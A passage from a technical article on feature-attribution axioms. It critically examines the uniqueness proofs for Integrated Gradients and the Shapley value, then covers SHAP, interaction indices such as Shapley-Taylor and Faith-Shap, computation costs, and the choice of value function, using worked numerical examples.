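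Sundararajan and colleagues' second claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that is symmetry-preserving. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in $x_1 x_2$ or $x_1 + x_2$. A method is symmetry-preserving if it gives symmetric features equal attributions whenever they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

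Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the idea with $x_1 x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. A path that sags below the diagonal therefore gives $x_1$ less than $x_2$. A path that strays to both sides might still balance the two areas, so the general proof uses a symmetric function that is flat except around one stretch where the path is off the diagonal. (The function in the 2017 proof has two conflicting values at some points, which Lerma and Lucas corrected.)

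This proves that two features must move together if they start at the same value and end at the same value. It doesn't restrict the path when their values differ, as they nearly always do. Lerma and Lucas gave the first counterexample, a line with a bend that disappears when the values match. They describe the path as monotone, but it can double back. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.1), for instance, the second feature first drops below zero.

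The appendix of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn has a cleaner example. From a baseline of zero, their path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i\, t^{\,x_i^2}$$

If two features have the same input value, they have the same exponent and move together, so the method is symmetry-preserving. If the values differ, the path curves. For the input (1, 0.5), the first feature follows $t$ and the second follows $0.5\,t^{1/4}$, which means that the second has covered half its distance when the first has covered only a sixteenth. For $f = x_1 x_2$ this gives

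$$A_1 = \int_0^1 0.5\,t^{1/4}\,dt = 0.4 \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t \times 0.125\,t^{-3/4}\,dt = 0.1$$

Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 to each. Both methods are monotone path methods that preserve symmetry and divide the same output of 0.5, so the second claim is false.

A stronger symmetry axiom doesn't single out Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn required that when two symmetric features swap values, they also swap attributions. The curved path already satisfies this, since at (0.5, 1) it gives 0.1 and 0.4. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers a stricter axiom, which requires equal attributions for symmetric features whatever their values. That contradicts the other axioms. For $x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), completeness, dummy and linearity force the attributions to be 1 and 3.

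Another axiom, affine scale invariance, does rule out the curved path. It requires attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's unit or zero point, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the input, the baseline and the model to match. Suppose we measure the second feature in units half as large. The input (1, 0.5) becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes $x_1 x_2 / 2$. The path is now straight, and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each, although only the unit has changed.

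Lerma and Lucas called their bent path artificial and saw no reason to stop using straight paths. That seems right as practical advice, but preferring the simplest path is a much weaker argument than proving that no other path satisfies the axioms.

### Four repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four theorems that each pick out Integrated Gradients:

| Methods in the running | Axioms | What does the selecting |
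|---|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | symmetry-preserving, affine scale invariance | affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | proportionality |
| All attribution methods | completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, for analytic models | a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | the rule for products |

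In the first theorem, symmetry makes the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) straight, and affine scale invariance makes every other path a stretched copy of it. The theorem also depends on the restriction to a single path, since the Shapley value satisfies both axioms and is excluded only because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a single path because it takes the least computation. That helps with large networks, but it has no bearing on which features were important.

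The second theorem relies on proportionality, an axiom from cost sharing. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, then the attributions from a zero baseline must be proportional to the features' values. For example, suppose a fund pays out 1 once the total invested reaches 1, and one investor puts in 1 while another puts in 3. Proportionality gives them ¼ and ¾. But either investment would have been enough by itself, so arguably each investor deserves ½, which is the split given by the Shapley value.

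Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for investments than for machine learning. But together with affine scale invariance, it also covers any model that depends on a weighted sum of its features, such as logistic regression, and divides the change in output in proportion to each feature's weight times its value. Many people would accept this convention for such simple models, but it is harder to accept that it should determine the attributions for every deep network, as the theorem implies. The theorem repairs a similar claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, who had also borrowed a result about cost shares without ruling out negative shares.

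Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions across features and across models. Suppose that everywhere between baseline and input, a small increase in feature $i$ adds no more to model $F$ than a small increase in feature $j$ adds to model $G$. Then the attribution to $i$ in $F$, divided by the change in $i$ from baseline to input, must be no larger than the same ratio for $j$ in $G$. A feature that doesn't change must get zero attribution.

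For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$ and $G = x_2^2/2$, with baseline zero and input (1, 0.5). The gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ and the gradient of $G$ with respect to $x_2$ are both $x_2$, so $x_1$ in $F$ and $x_2$ in $G$ must receive the same attribution per unit of change. Since $G$ depends only on $x_2$, that feature receives the whole output of 0.125 for a change of 0.5, or 0.25 per unit. In $F$, $x_1$ changes by 1, so it must receive 0.25, which rules out the 0.4 from the curved path. The proof repeats this step for products of any powers and then approximates other smooth models by polynomials. For ReLU networks, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity, or else a version of symmetric monotonicity that replaces gradients with small finite differences.

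This seems the most persuasive of the four, because it doesn't stipulate how to divide credit for any particular kind of model. It still assumes that an attribution should depend on rates of change all the way from baseline to input, and that equal rates should get equal credit whichever feature they belong to.

The fourth theorem assumes a rule for dividing the output between features. Suppose the model is $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$ and both features are 2 above the baseline, so the output is $2^{101}$. The rule divides this in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to the first feature and 1/101 to the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this equitable and call an equal split naive. But moving either feature back to its baseline reduces the output to zero, which is a reasonable argument for an equal split.

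To extend the result from products to other models, the theorem requires that the attributions of a model's Taylor approximations, which are sums of such products, approach the attributions of the model itself. This works only if the approximations converge everywhere from the baseline to the input. For the sigmoid, a standard function in neural networks, the approximations around zero diverge at distances greater than π. Integrated Gradients therefore fails the condition at an input of 10, so the theorem must be restricted to a narrower class of models than the one it is stated for.

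### How much the core axioms already settle

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had to add axioms because the usual ones allow too many methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, which sounds like the opposite complaint. They begin with models that use only one feature. Dummy assigns zero to every other feature, so by completeness the one used feature gets the entire change in output. Linearity then fixes the attributions for any sum of one-feature models. This is why every path in the loan example gave the same 20 and −32.

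A smooth model is nearly such a sum close to any given point, where its tangent plane approximates it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau split a model $f$ into its tangent plane at the input and a remainder $R$. For every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity,

$$A(f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + A(R)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The first term is the gradient times the change from the baseline. They then bound the second term for methods that are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs can change its attributions only by a proportionally small amount. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the length of $A(R)$ is at most $LdM/2$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods agree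 on it exactly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that methods satisfying the axioms tend to resemble the gradient times the input. The resemblance depends on the curvature and can be poor. In the loan example, the gradient term is (+4, −48) and Integrated Gradients gives (+12, −40), so the remainder is (+8, +8). For income, the remainder is twice the gradient term. The bound on the remainder also grows with the number of features. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but as the smoothing gets finer, the curvature at the kinks grows without limit, and the bound grows with it.

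Integrated Gradients isn't Lipschitz in their sense. Adding $0.01 \sin(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2))$ to a model never changes an output by more than 0.01. Yet with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it adds 100 to the first attribution and subtracts 100 from the second, because the added term's partial derivatives are 100 and −100 everywhere on the line between those points. Their theorem does apply to the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, which uses only the model's outputs. For Integrated Gradients, a direct calculation gives a similar bound, $M\sqrt{d}/2$. In the loan example, with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $M$ is 16 and the bound is $8\sqrt{2} \approx 11.3$, which is exactly the length of (+8, +8).

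Completeness can't hold without a baseline, because a method's attributions can't always add up to the output itself. A model that returns 5 for every input depends on no feature, so by the dummy axiom all its attributions are zero, and they can't add up to 5. The same problem affects part of the output of the bank's additive rule, since the constant 20 doesn't come from any feature. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that users could read the attributions as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. That can work for a particular model, but no method can guarantee it for every model.

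The second result is about a local version of the dummy axiom, which gives a feature zero attribution if changing it by a limited amount from its input value doesn't affect the output. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50, and compares an applicant with an income of 60 to a baseline of 40. Raising or lowering the applicant's income by 5 doesn't change the decision, so the local axiom requires an attribution of zero. Completeness and the ordinary dummy axiom together require an attribution of 1, the whole difference between approval and rejection, so no method can satisfy all three axioms.

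Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by keeping only the linearity axiom. They assign attributions to models that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then add these to get attributions for other models. This allows many more methods, but the user must choose the attributions for the box models.

The two complaints are compatible, because the core axioms fix the attributions for the parts of a model in which features act separately but leave a great deal of freedom where features act together. For the loan applicant, every axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add is in effect a rule for dividing the remaining −16 among the features.

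### What uniqueness would prove

If a bank accepts symmetric monotonicity and the other axioms in that theorem, it must report +12 for the applicant's income, because any other number would violate one of those axioms. This helps if the bank must divide the −28 and wants to defend the division. But the axioms don't cover what happens if the applicant gets a raise, so the proof doesn't answer that question.

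Samet and Tauman's results on prices show that the Aumann-Shapley price and the gradient are each unique for their own set of axioms, the gradient up to a constant multiple. Only the gradient correctly predicts what a raise would add to this applicant's score, so uniqueness alone is not enough to choose between them.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn draw a similar conclusion from their theorems. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they take the axioms that single out Integrated Gradients to describe the contexts where it is preferable. They expect other contexts to require properties that would rule it out.

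## The Shapley axioms, SHAP and the splitting of joint effects

In the loan example, the axioms left open only how to divide the −16 that appears when income and history both change. The Shapley value splits such joint effects equally, and Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. His proof relies on each player either taking part or staying out, whereas a feature can also take any value between its baseline and its input.

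### A bakery with three partners

A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function $v$, which gives the amount each group of players, or coalition, can earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing. Suppose Ana bakes bread, Ben runs a shop and Cal makes deliveries. Ana alone earns 10 a day, Ana and Ben together earn 18, Ana and Cal together earn 10, and all three together earn 24. Without Ana there is no bread, so nobody earns anything.

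Let the three join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in earnings when he or she joins:

| Order of joining | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana, Ben, Cal | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana, Cal, Ben | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Cal, Ana, Ben | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 6 | 2 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the general formula is

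$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount player $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Cal adds 6 when Ana and Ben are both there already and nothing otherwise. They both come before Cal in two of the six orders, so Cal gets 6 × 2/6 = 2.

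### Four axioms and one rule

Efficiency, the game theorists' name for completeness, requires the payments to add up to what all the players earn together. Symmetry requires equal payments for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The dummy axiom requires that a player who never adds anything receive nothing. Additivity, the counterpart of linearity, requires that when two games are combined, each player's payment be the sum of that player's payments in the separate games.

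The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms starts with unanimity games, the simplest kind. In a unanimity game, a coalition earns a fixed amount $c$ if it includes every member of a given group $T$, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $c$ divided by the size of $T$.

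Every game is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The bakery is the sum of a game worth 10 for Ana alone, one worth 8 for Ana and Ben, and one worth 6 for all three. Additivity then fixes the payments. Ana gets 10 + 4 + 2 = 16, Ben gets 4 + 2 = 6 and Cal gets 2, as before. In general, the amount for group $T$ is

$$a(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

and a player's Shapley value is the sum of $a(T)/|T|$ over all the groups that include the player. The amount $a(T)$ is what the members of $T$ earn together beyond what the smaller groups among them account for. It can be negative, like the loan applicant's −16.

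### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating a model's features as players. They observed that six existing methods, among them DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires $g$ to equal the model's output when all the features are present, which is completeness again. Missingness requires zero attribution for any feature absent from the input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the text. All six methods already had this property, and Lundberg and Lee needed it mainly to adapt the game-theoretic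 proof to their setting.

Consistency is the key axiom. If a bank retrains its model and income now adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other features are present, then income's attribution must not fall. This is easier to defend than additivity, because developers compare successive versions of a model, whereas few people have any intuition for what the sum of two games should mean.

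Lundberg and Lee stated that only the Shapley value has all three properties. They relied on a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985, which also assumes symmetry, and wrongly argued that symmetry was redundant. A counterexample is the rule that always adds the features in one fixed order, say income first, and credits each with the change it makes. The credits sum to the total. If a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another in every circumstance, it also does so at its fixed place in the order, so the rule is consistent. But for the loan applicant it gives (+20, −48), which is not the Shapley value. If symmetry is also required, Young's theorem applies and the Shapley value is the only answer.

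Even the corrected theorem assumes a value function, which the model doesn't provide. Someone has to choose one by deciding what the model outputs when only some features are known. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have done this in several ways with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is too harsh on the theorem, which holds for each value function, but it is a fair criticism of citing the theorem as proof that a particular set of SHAP scores is the right one. The examples below use the simplest choice, in which a missing feature takes its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method Baseline Shapley.

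### The smaller of two numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues compared the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients uses the straight line between these points, where $x_1$ is the smaller number, so it credits $x_1$ with the whole rise in output from 0 to 1 and gives (1, 0). The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present, which makes this a unanimity game. Sundararajan and colleagues called $x_1$ the critical variable, but thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

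The methods differ because they evaluate the model at different points. The Shapley value needs only the outputs at the four points where each feature is at its baseline or input value. The function $x_1x_2/3$ matches the minimum at all four, so it gets the same Shapley values. Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) for $x_1x_2/3$ and (1, 0) for the minimum. This violates consistency, which requires the attributions to match because each feature adds the same amount in both models, whatever else is present. Someone who cares how the model behaves between those four points may well count this difference in favour of Integrated Gradients.

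*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, a 2019 paper by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, cites a 1972 result by Guillermo Owen that links the Shapley value to Integrated Gradients. Suppose each feature is present with some probability, independently of the others, and take the model's average output as a function of these probabilities. Integrating the gradient of this function along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal, gives the Shapley value. The Shapley value is therefore Integrated Gradients applied to a smoothed version of the model. In the example, the smoothed version is the product of the two probabilities, and its value of 1 is split equally between the two features.

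*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) defines a family of methods ranging from the Shapley value to Integrated Gradients. It divides each feature's move from baseline to input into steps, computes Shapley values with every step as a player, and adds up the values for each feature's steps. With one step per feature, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. With two steps each, the attributions for the minimum are (⅔, ⅓), and as the steps get finer they approach the (1, 0) of Integrated Gradients. On a German credit dataset, including the intermediate steps changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

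Belahcen and Mussard describe equal splitting as a bias that their method corrects, but this assumes that the model's behaviour between the two end points should count. In one of their examples, an applicant has no checking account, and this feature has no intermediate values. For such features, they use a weighted average of the outputs at the two end points. If no feature has intermediate values, these averages contain no information beyond the end points, and the split is equal again.

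Each method also satisfies a desirable axiom that the other breaks. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) lists demand monotonicity as a property of Baseline Shapley that Integrated Gradients lacks. Under this axiom, if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. When $x_2$ stays at 3 and $x_1$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the Integrated Gradients attribution of $x_1$ drops from 2.9 to 0, because $x_2$ has become the smaller number. The Baseline Shapley attribution of $x_1$ rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, the axiom illustrated earlier by the two investors in a fund, but Baseline Shapley breaks it.

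### Three models with the same attributions

Where the two methods agree, the result can still leave out something important. Take a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1) and three models with two yes-or-no features:

| Model | Attribution | Output at (1, 1) | Output after setting $x_1$ to 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (½, ½) | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |

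Removing the first feature lowers the output by 1 under AND, by ½ under the average and not at all under OR, yet the attributions are (½, ½) in all three models. In each model the features are interchangeable and the output rises by 1, so any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features equally must give these attributions.

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives different scores for the three models: (1, 1) for AND, (½, ½) for the average and (0, 0) for OR. Only the average's scores add up to 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) calls the method leave-one-out and uses the AND game to show that it isn't complete. The AND scores are still correct, because removing either feature while the other is present removes the whole output.

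The gap widens with more features. If a model outputs 1 only when a hundred conditions all hold, each condition gets 0.01, even though the output would fall to zero if any one of them failed. A reader could easily take 0.01 to mean that a condition hardly matters.

### Objections to additive credit

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms poorly fit the idea of feature importance. One of their objections is that the scores must sum to a fixed total, so adding a feature changes every feature's share, even if the new feature adds no information.

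Their example has features A, B and C, where C always equals B in the data. Suppose the value function fills in missing features from their distribution given the known ones, so that knowing C gives the same information as knowing B. As a numerical illustration, let the value be 1 when A and at least one of B and C are known, and 0 otherwise. With only A and B as players, each gets ½. With C included, A gets ⅔, and B and C get ⅙ each. A's score has risen by a third, and B and C together score less than B did alone, although the predictions are the same for every real case. If B is a protected characteristic and C an innocuous feature that tracks it, the outcome of a fairness audit depends on whether the auditor lists C.

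Kumar and colleagues discuss a remedy from Christopher Frye and colleagues, who give up symmetry and average only over orders that place causes before their effects. If B causes C, then C gets zero. Kumar and colleagues say that the scores of A and B then return to what they were without C. This is false if the three remaining orders have equal weight, because A still gets ⅔ and B gets ⅓. Their broader objection, that the scores depend on how much the analyst happens to know about the causes, is sounder.

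They also question whether people want credit divided into additive shares. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles grow long wings if they are kept warm and carry at least one of two mutations. People explain the long wings of a beetle with both mutations by citing the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. This is the same game as the one with the duplicate feature. The Shapley value gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation, although removing either mutation alone would change nothing.

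Game theorists have criticized additivity as a mathematical convenience that is less innocuous than the other axioms. Without it, the other axioms would allow equal shares for all the features a model uses, which would turn the loan applicant's (+10, −16) under the bank's additive rule into (−3, −3). Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to get sensible answers for additive models, but argue that it offers no similar help with other models. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, the expected output with any feature missing is zero, so every feature gets an equal share whatever its value. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 10), each feature gets 5, even though raising $x_1$ by 1 would add 10 to the output and raising $x_2$ by 1 would add only 1.

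An equal split is still defensible here as a way to divide credit, since the product needs both factors. But the objection holds when the scores are used to judge which change would move the output most. *Shapley Residuals*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues), treats Shapley scores as additive approximations to nonlinear models and sets out to quantify their limits.

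### Scores for pairs and groups

An obvious repair is to stop forcing joint effects into individual scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index also scores groups of features, up to a size $k$ that the user chooses. With $k = 2$, a single feature's score is what it adds when nothing else is present. For a pair, the method draws a random order, takes the set $S$ of features that come before both, and computes

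$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The pair's score is the average over all orders. AND now gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair. The average of the two features gets ½ for each feature and 0 for the pair, and OR gets 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. The loan applicant gets +20 for income, −32 for history and −16 for the combination, so the −16 doesn't have to be split between income and history.

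Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", one interaction, which they interpreted as negation, accounted for 78% of the total change in the score. A method that scores words individually would have had to divide this 78% between words whose effects depend on each other.

The problem returns as soon as a joint effect involves more than $k$ features, because the scores must absorb it somehow. The four Shapley axioms extend naturally to groups, but Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, stress that they no longer determine a single index. Researchers have added different conditions to get uniqueness back:

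- The older Shapley interaction index defines a pair's score from a feature's Shapley value with its partner always present and with its partner always absent. Scores for features and pairs together no longer sum to the output, so completeness fails.
- Shapley-Taylor keeps completeness and assigns the joint effect of a larger group entirely to sets of size $k$, leaving nothing for smaller ones.
- Faith-Shap also keeps completeness. It chooses the scores so that adding up the scores of the features and groups inside each coalition predicts the coalition's value as closely as possible, in a weighted least-squares sense. Tsai and colleagues proved that only one index of this kind satisfies the four extended axioms.

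A model that outputs 1 only if three features are all present shows how far apart these are. With scores for single features and pairs, the results are:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores | Predicted output with one feature removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value, no pairs | ⅓ | none | 1 | ⅔ |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ | 1⅙ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ |
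| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 | ⅙ |

The last column shows the sum of the scores for the remaining features and pairs. The true output is 0. Faith-Shap comes closest, but it gives negative scores to features that never lower the output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ to object to similar negative scores derived from the Shapley interaction index. One would expect each feature to get a score of 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. Faith-Shap gives each feature $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 6.

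Tsai and colleagues reply with their own example, in which a task needs at least two people from a team of eleven. Each person contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.2 on average through lack of cooperation. A group of five earns 3, but the full team earns 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor scores every person and every pair at zero, because neither one person alone nor the whole team earns anything. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the example's 1 and −0.2, and these scores predict 2.8 for a group of five.

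The choice is between individual scores that stay free of large joint effects and scores that predict the value of intermediate coalitions. The axioms can't settle this choice, because both indices satisfy the extended versions of all four. But a user who wants to know what happens when some features are removed has a reason to prefer Faith-Shap.

### When nothing needs splitting

For one class of models, individual scores lose nothing. A generalized additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, with no interactions:

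$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that interventional SHAP, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones, recovers these curves exactly. In this simplest case, learning $x_i$ replaces the average height of curve $i$ with its height at $x_i$ and changes no other term, whichever features are already known. Feature $i$ therefore contributes $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$ in every order, and that is its attribution. This holds however the features are correlated.

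This makes the scores useful for prediction. If the bank's model has no interactions, an analyst can plot the income attributions of many applicants against their incomes and get the model's income curve, shifted up or down by a constant. The difference between two points on the curve is exactly the effect of moving from one income to the other. The analyst can't find the slope from a single applicant's score, because it is only one point on the curve.

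When features interact, applicants with the same income can get different income scores, because each score includes a share of income's joint effects with other features. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from census data. The Shapley values for age scatter around a curve, and the scatter shrinks as their method, $n$-Shapley Values, moves joint effects into separate scores. With scores for groups of up to $n$ features, the method recovers any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features. They prove the same for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap.

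The result is reassuring only if we know that the interactions are small, and individual scores can't show that, as the AND and average models demonstrate. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained on the same type of data relied on very high-order interactions. A complete description of such a model needs a score for every group of features. Ten features would need more than a thousand scores, too many to be a useful explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that Shapley values don't approximate the model near the input and have no connection with its gradient, contrary to a common belief.

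### What computation costs

An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each new player. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) divides the energy used by a batch of language-model requests among the requests, and measures the energy used by each coalition of requests in a separate run. Eight requests take 255 runs, and 32 would take about 4.3 billion.

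Some models allow shortcuts for computing Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found one for functions that return the largest of their inputs, which reduces the computation from exponential in the number of inputs to roughly quadratic. *TokenShapley* (2025), which traces generated text back to individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the context, uses the fact that exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models can be computed in polynomial time. For other models, people estimate the values by sampling.

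The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw some orders at random and average the contributions. The credits in each order add up to the total, so completeness holds exactly with any number of orders. A feature that never changes the output gets exactly zero. Additivity also holds if the same orders are used for both models. Symmetry holds only on average. For AND, one order gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), and with 100 orders each score is typically off from ½ by about 0.05. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single order already takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than Integrated Gradients needs.

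Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits the additive formula $g$ to the values of many coalitions by weighted regression. A coalition of $s$ players out of $n$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the fit must match both, which guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley value. A regression over a sample of coalitions can violate the dummy axiom. For example, if the model computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$ and ignores a third feature, and the sample contains the three pairs but no single features, the fitted scores are (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). They sum to 1, but the unused feature should get 0. A larger sample would bring its score towards zero.

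Heavy computation is harder to avoid with language models, because each coalition requires another call to the model. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which proves that Baseline Shapley satisfies a set of axioms for models that read financial text, lists computational complexity as a notable limitation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies SHAP to language models that classify financial records, using a sampler based on feature orderings with a setting that cut the number of calls to a fifth. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) scores the words of a question and the parts of an image to find out whether a model answers from the question alone. It describes FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the scores, spreading the computation over many inputs. Predicted scores satisfy the axioms only as far as the predictions are accurate. A user can restore completeness by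 dividing the discrepancy equally among the features, but unused features would then receive part of it.

Language models add a further difficulty, because they usually choose their words at random from a distribution and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot and colleagues studied what this does to the axioms. They remove parts of a prompt and measure how similar the answer is to the answer for the full prompt. Their proofs lead to this comparison:

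| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer for every comparison | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of the prompt | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Completeness fails in the first row because the calculation adds the value of most coalitions in one place and subtracts it in another, and the two values don't cancel if the model produces a new answer each time. Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it solves this and requires fewer model calls.

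The entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker guarantees than they seem. As Naudot and colleagues explain, the axioms apply only if the measured values meet their conditions, so a part of the prompt must get zero if adding it never changed a measured value. When answers are random, even an irrelevant part will usually appear to change something. Suppose a prompt has two parts, neither of which has any influence, and the model's answer scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The measured values might be 0 for the empty prompt, 1 for the first part, 0 for the second and 1 for both. The Shapley values are then 1 and 0, so the first part gets all the credit despite having no influence, even though every axiom holds for the measured values. Averaging 100 answers per coalition would cut the typical error to a tenth but require 100 times as many calls.

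## Missing features, unused features and the meaning of a zero score

Shapley's theorem requires a value function, which a model doesn't supply. Some choices of value function can give half the credit to a feature the model never uses.

### Three value functions

Let $S$ be the set of known features, $x_S$ their values in the input, and $\bar S$ the missing features. Researchers use three main value functions:

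- The single-baseline value function takes the missing values from one reference input: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$.
- The interventional value function draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- The conditional value function averages over only those cases that share the known values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

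Suppose the bank knows only that an applicant has an income of 60. With a single baseline, it assumes the applicant has the typical 10 years of history. With the interventional function, it scores the applicant using each past applicant's history in turn and averages the scores. With the conditional function, it does the same but uses only past applicants who also had an income of 60.

Interventional SHAP is the average of the Baseline Shapley scores over baselines drawn from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it equals conditional SHAP when the features are independent. Otherwise the two usually differ. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but their software used the interventional function as an approximation because it is much easier to compute.

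### A feature that the function never reads

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the input is (1, 1). In the data, $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---:|---:|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP scores** | **(1, 0)** | **(½, ½)** |

The value functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The interventional function still averages over $x_1$ and equals 0. The conditional function conditions on $x_2$, so $x_1$ must also be 1. The two players are therefore interchangeable in the conditional game, and each gets half of the total.

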